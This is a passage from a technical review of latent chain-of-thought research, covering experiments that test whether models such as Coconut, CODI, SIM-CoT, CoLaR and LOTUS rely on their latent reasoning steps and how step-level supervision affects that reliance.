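| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The 58% comes from a repeat run of the model that scored 61%, and small numerical differences explain the gap. Reinforcement learning added 10 points with the model's own thoughts, 10 with the fixed vector and 13 with no thoughts. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the information about the board in the thoughts. The paper claims that the changed weights produce the improvement without using the thoughts' contents.

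Removing the model's thoughts lowered its performance by just 2 points in the larger test, but its play collapsed when they were replaced with zeros. The model had never received a zero vector in training, so the collapse probably reflects an unfamiliar input. Testing only zeros would have wrongly suggested that the model could barely play without its thoughts.

Kshirsagar also found that thoughts from different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. This fits the other results but is weak evidence on its own. The vectors (10, 0.7) and (10, −0.7) have a similarity of 0.99, but the sign of the second coordinate could encode a yes-or-no fact about the board. The substitution tests are more convincing because they remove small differences as well as large ones.

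Unlike in step supervision, the thoughts in this study had no labelled targets, and reinforcement learning scored only the text after them. The model also wrote three sections of analysis before giving its move, so it could do its reasoning there instead of in the thoughts. The results come from one training run. Kshirsagar contrasts them with those for Switch, a latent reasoner for mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved using latent steps, replacing the steps' vectors with random ones lowered its score by 9.5 points, and skipping the steps lowered it by 19. How much a model relies on its thoughts may therefore depend on the task.

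### Swapping thoughts between questions

Text-only models can also bypass their latent steps. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic problems, using either written steps or Coconut. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. For each question, they replaced the written steps or the five continuous thoughts with those from a different question. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the percentage of answers that changed.

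| Model | Written steps: accuracy | Answers changed | Continuous thoughts: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

The models relied much less on continuous thoughts than on written steps. But the thoughts had some influence, since swapping them changed between 8% and 23% of answers. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

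MMLU is also a poor test of whether these models use latent reasoning. As Viveiros and colleagues point out, the models were trained on logic but tested on knowledge. A model can recall a fact without intermediate steps, so its thoughts may have had nothing to add. The result shows that attention to the question and knowledge in the weights can be enough to answer such questions, but not that a model would bypass its thoughts on a problem that required several steps.

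A model can also bypass both the latent steps and the reasoning a question requires by following a superficial clue. In another experiment, Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 with Coconut on questions that require combining several facts. Before each question, they added a passage about the correct answer without identifying it as the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage was about the correct answer, 13% with no passage, and close to zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

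They attribute this to latent reasoning because errors caused by the clue rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written steps, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But the second epoch also gave the model more practice with the misleading clue. A model trained for two epochs with only written steps might have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous thoughts.

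### Different routes for different tasks

The matched comparisons by Aswal and colleagues avoid the mismatch between training and testing. They trained GPT-2 separately for each task and then removed the thoughts at test time. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. Models trained with the same method can therefore differ by task in how much they depend on their thoughts.

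The training schedule also mattered. When Coconut's training occasionally mixed in other stages, removing the thoughts raised GSM8K accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, so the thoughts did affect the answers, but mostly for the worse.

A model can also use several routes at once. In tests of CODI on GSM8K, restoring the question's hidden states recovered much of the original output, and so did restoring the latent thoughts.

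### Influence between latent steps

Li and colleagues looked for skips by changing one latent step and measuring the effects at later ones. They used Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, all with six latent steps. First, they set one step to zero and let the model recompute everything after it. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others.

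To trace the influence from step $t$ to a later step $s$, they zeroed step $t$, stopped the model at step $s$ and had it answer from there. They compared the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens with those from an undisturbed run stopped at the same point:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{base}}^{(s)} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{zero }t}^{(s)}\right)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Six steps give 15 pairs, five of them neighbours, so evenly spread influence would put one third of the total between neighbouring steps. With written solutions, neighbouring steps accounted for at least 60% of the total in every model. Their share was markedly lower for latent reasoning, where zeroing an early step often had its largest effect several steps later, and in Coconut often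 on the final step.

Li and colleagues interpret these patterns as skip connections. But the model recomputes all the steps after the zeroed one, so $W_{1,6}$ includes influence that travels through steps 2 to 5. Suppose step 1 holds the 9 and each later step passes it along until step 6 multiplies it by 3. Zeroing step 1 might barely change the answer read from step 2, which doesn't yet contain 27, but would change the answer read from step 6. The graph would then show a long skip even though the model uses every step. To distinguish a real skip from influence passed through the steps between, a researcher would have to zero step 1 while keeping steps 2 to 5 at their original values. If the answer at step 6 still changed, the influence must have bypassed those steps.

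## Experiments with step-level supervision in language models

None of the text-only models that bypassed their latent steps had a labelled target for each step. Newer methods supply these targets, which usually makes latent reasoning more accurate. There is much less evidence that the targets make models use the supervised steps.

### SIM-CoT, CoLaR and LOTUS

SIM-CoT adds a step loss to Coconut or CODI. Let $z_k$ be the $k$-th latent state and $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$ the tokens of the $k$-th written step. During training, a second language model with the same architecture receives $z_k$, but not the question, and has to write out the step:

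$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_t \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t})$$

In the pens problem, the decoder would have to write "4+5=9" from the first latent state and "3×9=27" from the second. The gradient passes through the decoder into $z_k$ and then into the main model. The answer loss is the usual one, so the main model can attend to both the question and the latents when it answers.

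Wei and colleagues designed SIM-CoT to make training stable. When they raised the number of latents in Coconut from three to five, accuracy fell to as low as 12.5%. The latents in the failed model were nearly identical and mostly decoded to numbers, with operators such as + and − missing. With SIM-CoT, training remained stable with 8 and 16 latent tokens.

CoLaR, which Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, compresses the written solution instead. It adds up the embeddings of $c$ consecutive tokens and divides by $\sqrt{c}$. A plain average of two uncorrelated embeddings would have half their variance, whereas dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ preserves it. At each latent position, a small network takes the hidden state and predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every coordinate $e$ of the next compressed embedding. In the version for simpler problems, the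 loss for one coordinate is, up to a constant,

$$(\mu - e)^2 + \sigma^2 - \alpha \log \sigma$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction, and $\alpha$ controls how much the latents vary when the model samples them. The vocabulary head must also predict the answer and one randomly chosen token from each compressed group. A later reinforcement learning stage rewards correct answers.

During CoLaR's supervised training, the latent positions hold compressed embeddings of the correct solution, not the model's own predictions. The answer loss therefore trains the model to answer given the correct steps, much like ordinary training on written solutions. The model doesn't have to use its own predicted latents until test time.

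LOTUS supervises many more states. On Llama models, Fan and colleagues place six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question, with one block for each written step. They run the whole model over these 150 positions repeatedly, adding the output of each pass to the input of the next. After the last pass, they train position $j$ of block $i$ to predict token $j$ of step $i$ through the vocabulary head. The step loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all the step tokens. In the pens problem, the first block would spell out "4+5=9" and the second "3×9=27" at the same time. The answer tokens attend to the final latent states and to the stored states for the question, so the model can still bypass the latents.

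### Gains in accuracy

The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. The first six rows come from Wei and colleagues' tests of SIM-CoT, and the last comes from the LOTUS ablation.

| Latent method and model | No step loss | With step loss | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
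| CODI, Llama 3B | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| CODI, Llama 8B | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| LOTUS, Llama 3B | 63.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

Step supervision raised accuracy every time, by 0.6 to 9 points. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written reasoning, while SIM-CoT was 9.2 points behind written reasoning. Part of LOTUS's advantage over SIM-CoT comes from the repeated passes, since LOTUS did slightly better than SIM-CoT even without its step loss.

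These gains don't show that the models use the supervised steps, because the gains could come from the step loss's effect on the shared weights. In Coconut, a step loss can also prevent training from collapsing. In LOTUS's readout, the correct token had the highest score at 9.4% of step-token positions without the step loss and 70.9% with it, but accuracy rose by only 6.7 points. The unsupervised version may have held the steps in a form that the vocabulary head couldn't read, or it may have solved the problems in another way.

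Training with the step loss and no answer loss left the readout at 9.1%, even though the step loss trains exactly this readout. Fan and colleagues conclude that the two losses are complementary and that the answer loss helps the latents form a coherent solution. An unsuccessful training run could also produce this figure, so the result is weak evidence that the answer depends on the labelled steps.

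LOTUS seems to need its latent computation. Cutting the passes from six to one at test time lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 22.7%, and shrinking each block from 25 positions to one lowered it to 51.4%. But a Llama model of the same size, trained to answer directly without latents, scored 38.3%, which is higher than LOTUS scored with one pass. The unfinished states therefore probably disrupted the answer as well as lacking useful information. Neither test changed a labelled step to see whether the answer changed with it.

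### Comparing types of supervision

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) compared several losses using the same model, GPT-2, and the same data, the expanded GSM8K set. They tried two ways of supervising each latent. Vector matching penalises the latent's squared distance from the average embedding of the corresponding written step. Reconstruction trains a decoder to write out the step from the latent, as in SIM-CoT. They combined each method with either an answer loss alone or Coconut's staged training, in which the model still has to write the later steps. The table shows the best accuracy in per cent.

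| Other training | No latent targets | Vector matching | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss alone | 18.3 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Staged training | 31.2 | 23.2 | 39.1 |

A model with no latents, trained only on answers, scored 18.7%, and one that wrote its steps scored 43.1%. Reconstruction therefore helped only in combination with staged training. This may be because training on the remaining written steps rewards latents that carry information the next step needs. Reaching 39.1% also required two vectors per step, as the score with one vector was 34.9%.

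Vector matching made both kinds of training worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target, because compressing a step into an average loses information. But when they gave the model only the correct averages, it scored 41.2%, two points below written reasoning. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from producing the right vectors rather than answering from them. These results also don't rule out CoLaR's approach, which compresses a few tokens at a time and trains the model to read the correct vectors.

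To measure how much of each step the latents contained, the researchers froze the trained models and fitted a new decoder to their latents. If $q$ is the decoder's probability for step $S$ given latent $L$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(S \mid L)] \;\geq\; H(S \mid L) = H(S) - I(L;S)$$

The decoder loss therefore sets a minimum for $I(L;S)$, the information the latent contains about the step. A lower loss raises this minimum, but the latent does not necessarily contain more information. Models with lower decoder losses were also more accurate, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the information preserved in the latents limits reasoning accuracy.

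The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The decoder measures what someone could recover from a latent, not whether the later layers recover it. It also resembles the decoder used to train the best model, which gives that model an advantage on this measure. Small changes to training changed accuracy about as much as the choice of step loss did. For example, staged training scored 31.2% when the researchers reset the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients at each stage, but 24.7% when they didn't.

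### Removing and corrupting the latents

Cui and colleagues tested dependence on the latents more directly. They compared two methods they class as weakly supervised, Coconut and CODI, with two they class as strongly supervised, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. Their SIM-CoT models build on CODI, so the closest comparison is between SIM-CoT and CODI.

The simplest test was to set the number of latent steps to zero. CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about 50%, or chance, on ProsQA. The accuracy of the other three methods, including SIM-CoT, hardly changed on ProsQA. SIM-CoT therefore did not depend on its latents for that task, even though it was trained with a labelled target for each one.

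They also added random noise to the latent embedding after latent reasoning finished. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate, so its length was about 2,800 on GPT-2 and 4,500 on Llama, over 100 times that of an average latent. For written reasoning, they added the same noise to the token just before the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding the noise.

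| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written steps | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

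Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and colleagues give Coconut's noisy score on GPT-2 and ProsQA as 97.8% instead of 89.0%.

The best evidence that step supervision makes a model depend more on its latents comes from Llama on GSM8K. CODI and SIM-CoT were about equally accurate without noise, but with noise CODI kept roughly half its accuracy and SIM-CoT kept less than a fifth. The difference nearly disappeared on GPT-2. CoLaR's scores fell sharply everywhere, but it was also much less accurate on GSM8K without noise, so a model can depend on its latents even when they aren't good.

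High accuracy under such heavy noise is strong evidence that a model doesn't need the corrupted latent, but low accuracy is harder to interpret. With written reasoning, corrupting one token brought accuracy to almost zero, far below guessing on ProsQA, even though all the other tokens still contained the solution. The noise must have kept the model from answering sensibly, and it may have done the same to some latent reasoners.

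Removing the latents raises a similar problem. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied two systems that solve maths problems using latents derived from images of written solutions. One of them, RoT, fell from 43% to 1% when its latents were deleted or replaced with random vectors. But it scored 42% with latents from a different problem and 43% with the same latents for every problem. RoT needed vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but they did not have to contain reasoning about the problem it was solving. Cui and colleagues did not swap CoLaR's latents between questions, so its collapse could have the same cause.

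The other system, DLR-SFT, showed the opposite pattern. It was trained to encode the written solution in its latents, and a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from them, but the model hardly used them to answer. Deleting them lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%, while hiding the question from the part of the model that produces the answer lowered it to 1%.

Maths problems pose a further difficulty because the last step usually contains the answer. In the pens problem, a strongly supervised model has to encode "3×9=27" in its final latents. It could get 27 by counting by colour, store it there and copy it when answering. Removing the latents would then ruin the answer even though the model never used the 9. Testing whether the model uses the intended steps would require an interchange intervention on the 9.

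### Why ProsQA is different

ProsQA's two-choice format may itself make latents less important. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained one Coconut model on ordinary GSM8K questions and another on the same questions with two answers to choose from. They replaced all the latents with those from another question and measured how often the answer changed. Over training, this share rose from 89% to 93% for the ordinary questions and fell from 33% to 11% for the two-choice questions.

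A numeric answer also changes more easily than a choice between two letters, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The opposite trends are more informative, although the two models differed in starting point as well as answer format. The trends suggest that a model can learn to choose between two options without relying much on its latents, even on arithmetic.

Cui and colleagues made Coconut more sensitive to noise on ProsQA with two changes to training, neither of which gave the latents targets. They kept earlier-stage examples in the training mix, and in the early stages they trained the model to write only the next step, without the later steps or the answer. Accuracy was 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, the model still scored around 94% under noise. Seeing the final answer less often seems to have discouraged the model from mapping questions directly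 to answers. But 4.4% is again far below what guessing would score, so the noise also disrupted this model's output.

### Fewer shortcuts and fewer alternatives

Cui and colleagues argue that stronger supervision limits how many possible solutions a latent can keep open. They first looked at a modified Coconut on GPT-2 that could switch from latents to written reasoning partway through. After one latent step, they sampled 100 continuations of each problem and found an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% for written reasoning. But the most common answer was correct about 44% of the time in both cases.

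They then let each method do all its reasoning in latents and counted the different answers in 100 samples:

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Coconut | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

On GPT-2, CoLaR produced far fewer different answers than the other methods. But SIM-CoT, which adds a step loss to CODI, produced slightly more than CODI on both models, and on Llama CoLaR produced more than either. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts reduce its variety. They may be right, but then weak supervision could lead to either more variety or less, which makes the trade-off hard to test. Different sampled answers may also reflect uncertainty rather than several solutions held in a latent. The trade-off is plausible, but most of the support for it here comes from CoLaR on GPT-2.

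A labelled step need not remove every alternative, either. LOTUS's latents gave some probability to valid steps from solutions other than the labelled one.

### Editing the question

Jin and colleagues ran a test that uses only the model's inputs and answers, not its hidden states. They edited ProsQA questions so that the right answer changed, and checked whether the model's answer changed too. In the example about Tom, changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" changes the right answer from lempus to scrompus. A model that follows the path of facts should give the new answer.

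Their algorithm first redirects the last arrow on the labelled path to the other option. It then searches the graph to check that Tom can no longer reach the original answer and can reach the other one. If a second path still leads to the original answer, it tries other arrows whose removal would cut off every path to that answer. This worked for 405 of the 500 test questions. The other 95 had too many alternative paths for a single edit to change the answer.

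Let $A$ be the original answer, $B$ the new one, and $\hat{y}(x)$ and $\hat{y}(x')$ the model's answers to the original and edited questions. Jin and colleagues measured

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) = A\big)$$

Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of originally correct predictions that follow the edit. It was 0.725 for a GPT-2 model that wrote its steps, 0.166 for Coconut, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for a model trained only on answers. Coconut answered 391 of the 405 original questions correctly, but kept the old answer to 326 of those after the edit. The model that wrote its steps answered fewer of the original questions correctly (75.6%), but was far more likely to get both versions right.

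Unfamiliar questions might confuse a model, so the researchers also made edits that left the right answer unchanged. On 345 questions that allowed both kinds of edit, Coconut scored 96.8% when the edit preserved the answer and 20.9% when the edit changed the answer. It could still handle edited text, although a model that ignored the edits would produce the same pattern. Coconut must often have chosen its answer using features of the question that the edit left unchanged.

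As latents replaced more of the written steps over two stages of training, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 0.695 to 0.283. The largest drop in responsiveness came when the third written step was removed, which left the shortest problems with no written steps. When Jin and colleagues delayed this removal by six epochs, responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 until then and fell to 0.44 afterward. The drop therefore followed the removal of the written step rather than the amount of training.

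### Adding a step loss to Coconut

Jin and colleagues then restored a target for each removed step. The latent that replaced "Every terpus is a brimpus", for instance, had to give the first token of "brimpus" through the vocabulary head. If $m$ latents replace written steps and $T$ is the set of remaining text tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T|+m}\left[\sum_{t \in T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

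where $h_j$ is the state fed into latent position $j$ and $c_j$ is its target token. This is a linear step loss with the same weight per token as the text. They trained models with and without it on a shorter schedule, starting from a checkpoint at which the model still wrote every step.

| Training on ProsQA | Accuracy on original questions (%) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, shorter schedule | 89.6 | 0.10 |
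| The same with a step loss | 95.6 | 0.30 |
| Written steps | 75.6 | 0.725 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in responsiveness was 0.15 to 0.24, so chance variation among the test questions can't explain it. Responsiveness rose by a similar amount, from 0.13 to 0.29, when training started from a later checkpoint. These results are good evidence that a linear step loss can change how a model responds to its question.

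But about 70% of the originally correct predictions still didn't follow the edit. The step loss also didn't prevent responsiveness from falling as the reasoning became latent. The supervised and unsupervised models were close when the third stage began, and the supervised one pulled ahead only from the fourth. The labels were imperfect, since in 17% of cases another concept in the same question began with the same token. The evidence comes from GPT-2 on one task, with one training run per version from each starting point.

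Keeping some steps in writing increased responsiveness more than supervising the latents did. In another run, the researchers mixed earlier-stage examples into training and let the model use two latents and write the remaining steps. Responsiveness was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for the standard model tested the same way, though accuracy on the original questions dropped to 83.6%. When the same model did all its reasoning in latents, responsiveness was 0.09.

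A model's answer can follow an edit without depending on the latents, because the edited fact is in the question. This seems to have happened in the original Coconut run. Near the end of training, its answers followed the edit for 65 pairs of questions. Jin and colleagues exchanged all the latents between original and edited questions at three points in training, and only two of 2,430 answers changed. If the latents had carried the difference between the two versions, the exchange should have changed many of the answers to those 65 pairs.

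The supervised runs were evaluated only by their answers, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.30 could likewise come from better use of the question. Exchanging the supervised model's latents in the same way would help show whether the edited fact now reaches the answer through those latents.

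## Whether training favours use of the supervised steps

A supervised model can write the step into its latents without using it and still match the losses of a model that uses the step to compute its answer. Which of these solutions training finds depends on the initial weights, on how fast different weights change, and usually also on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

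### The case for reuse

The step loss makes the model compute the 9 and keep it where a linear map can read it. Later layers begin with linear maps, so they should be able to read the 9 with little further learning. Counting by colour takes extra operations.

A small calculation shows how training could favour the supervised value. Suppose every question has three boxes, so the answer $t$ is always three times the supervised value. The designated state carries a signal $m_1 t$, a bypass carries $m_2 t$, and the last layer combines them with weights $a$ and $b$:

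$$\text{prediction} = (a\,m_1 + b\,m_2)\,t$$

Any weights with $a m_1 + b m_2 = 1$ give the right answer. Weight decay favours the pair with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$, for which the supervised value contributes a share of

$$a\,m_1 = \frac{m_1^2}{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

The supervised signal supplies half of the answer if the two signals are equally strong, and 90% if it is three times as strong as the other. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same split without weight decay if $a$ and $b$ start at zero, because every update changes them in the ratio $m_1 : m_2$. A step loss may well strengthen the supervised signal, because the loss falls as the correct value's lead grows.

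Training mixes the two routes here, but it becomes more selective with more layers. If $a$ is the product of two weights $p$ and $q$ in successive layers, the smallest possible value of $p^2 + q^2$ is $2|a|$. If the same holds for $b$, weight decay minimises $|a| + |b|$, which makes the answer depend only on the stronger signal. Weight decay also penalises the weights that do the bypass's arithmetic. Using the supervised value adds no such penalty, because the step loss already requires the weights that compute it.

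### The case against reuse

A route that works early can prevent the model from learning a better one. The gradient of the answer loss with respect to the score for 27 is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of 27. This is −0.99 when the probability is 0.01, but only −0.01 once a bypass has raised the probability to 0.99. The answer loss then does little to connect the answer to the 9. Weight decay still shrinks an unused weight, but only by about 1% over 10,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, both common choices.

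Models often learn simpler strategies first. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer to combine two premises while ignoring irrelevant ones. The model guessed among the possible conclusions for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combine two facts. It soon memorised the two-step training questions but took much longer to learn to answer new ones. During training, the researchers replaced the hidden state for the middle entity with a state for the same entity taken from another fact. Early on, this usually made the answer wrong. As accuracy on new questions rose, the model began to answer correctly with the replaced state, so a representation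 of the middle entity that different questions could share appeared only after memorisation.

Pretraining can also supply a circuit that bypasses the supervised steps. A language model that can already multiply and add may need little further training to count pens by colour, so the training needed to build that circuit no longer makes the model less likely to use it.

The supervised value may also appear too late. Suppose the readout recovers the 9 after layer 20, but the model's multiplication circuit is in layers 12 to 16. Those layers have already run, so the model needs another multiplication circuit in later layers to use the 9.

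### Copies of the same function

The argument from efficiency assumes that training finds efficient circuits, which it often doesn't. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do the same operation, addition modulo 100, on two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights and learned which ones they could switch off without harming one of the additions.

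The networks had learned two nearly separate adders. Used alone, the weights needed for the first addition gave 100% accuracy on first sums but only 1% on second sums. Switching off those weights in a feedforward network lowered accuracy on first sums to 20%, while accuracy on second sums stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

In another test, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest that moving data to an existing circuit is hard to learn because the same weights must move the data and transform it.

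These networks had to share a function, whereas a model trained with a step loss can read a value it has already computed, which may be much easier. But if the next operation exists only elsewhere in the network, the model must still move the value there or build a copy of the operation to use it.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for such copies in transformers that answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Their invented people each had 17 relations to other people. With 1,000 people, there are 17,000 single relations and 289,000 two-step combinations. Storing each relation once isn't enough, because by the time the model has found Bob's mother, it has passed the layers that stored the facts and can't look up her boss. It needs a second copy of the facts in later layers, which brings the total to 34,000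 stored relations, still far fewer than the 289,000 combinations it would otherwise have to memorise.

Earlier work found that transformers can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Johnston and colleagues used this limit to estimate the capacity of models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and compared it with the information needed to store one or two copies of the facts. The results best fitted two copies when models answered directly, and approached what one copy would allow when models wrote out the middle step. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers' own models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. But the models also failed on new questions in the pattern expected if they stored two copies.

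Some very small models memorised each two-step answer separately, even though combining facts would have given better results. So training can produce a solution that uses parameters inefficiently even when parameters are scarce. Johnston and colleagues also couldn't find the intermediate answer with probes in models that seemed to combine facts, which suggests that a model can use a step that probes have trouble detecting.

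### Running sums in multiplication

Multiplication seems to be a clear case in which supervising a step helps a model use it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained only on answers got fewer than 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It never learned the middle digits, and a 12-layer model did no better.

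The model reads and writes numbers from the units digit upwards. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, $c_k$ a digit of the product, and $r_k$ the carry. The supervised step is the running sum $\hat{c}_k$, the total for column $k$ including the carry from the previous column:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k/10 \rfloor$$

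For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

Bai and colleagues added a linear readout to two of the four attention heads in the second layer. Each readout predicts the running sum at the position where the model chooses the corresponding digit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(w_h \cdot z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

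Here $z_k^h$ is the output of head $h$ at that position, and $w_h$ is the readout's single row of weights. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy with this loss.

Most of the reverse-engineering concerned a different model, which scored 100% after learning from written steps that the trainers gradually removed. Its first layer stored products of digit pairs at various positions, and its second layer gathered the products it needed. A probe could read the running sum from this model much more accurately than from the one trained only on answers.

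The model with the step loss had a similar attention pattern, and it also had a second-layer head that attended to all the digits relevant to the current column. This shows where the model gathers information, but not whether it computes the digit from the supervised sum. The last block of neurons also receives the output of the two unsupervised heads and could compute the digit from that instead. Bai and colleagues did not test this by swapping running sums between problems.

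The model can't use the running sums in the way the equations suggest. In the example, the third column needs the carry from the second column's 10, but that 10 doesn't appear until the second layer, which can attend only to what the first layer produced at earlier positions. The model must therefore recompute the carry from the stored products, perhaps with help from the digits already written, and each supervised sum determines at most its own digit.

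The experiment is strong evidence that a step loss can help a model find a solution that it misses with the answer loss alone. It is weaker evidence that the model reuses the supervised steps, because the step loss may have helped mainly by training the first layer to store the right products.

### The middle fact of a two-step question

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, originally titled *The Two-Hop Curse*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans found no such benefit from supervising a step. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse was born.

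For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, training included the two-step question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for testing. The model learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but its direct answers to the test questions were no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues then supervised the middle fact at the output of block 10 of 32, on the last token describing the middle person. One loss required the vocabulary head to predict "Hay" from that state. The other pulled the state towards the input embedding of "Hay". Accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance with either loss.

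The step loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance level on the test questions. The model had learned to produce the labels it had seen but not to find the middle person in a new question, so on the test questions it had no readable middle fact to use.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to put the facts in a usable order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, then training all the layers on two-step questions. Accuracy was still at chance, so the wrong order of layers can't be the whole explanation. They note that their step loss rewards finding the middle fact but not using it for another lookup. They suggest that a state suited to producing the word "Hay" may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay.

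Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a model trained from scratch support this explanation. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. In a two-step question, the upper layers received the middle entity but couldn't look up the second fact unless other two-step training questions had used it. Making the top four layers share weights with the bottom four largely solved the problem, because the upper layers could then do the same lookups as the lower ones.

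A simpler change to the data can also help. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that training can fit the two facts using unrelated features. They added a task in which the model receives the middle entity and must return it unchanged, which was enough to make the model combine facts reliably in their synthetic setting.

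### Writing a step in a form the model can use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, retested Balesni and colleagues' losses on a variant in which only the first fact is new. The model might learn where a fictional person works, for example, and then have to say which city that real place is in. Shi compared the two earlier losses with a target vector $e_\ell(o)$, the original model's hidden state at layer $\ell$ when it reads the name of the entity $o$ in a sentence such as "This is about Japan". The loss is

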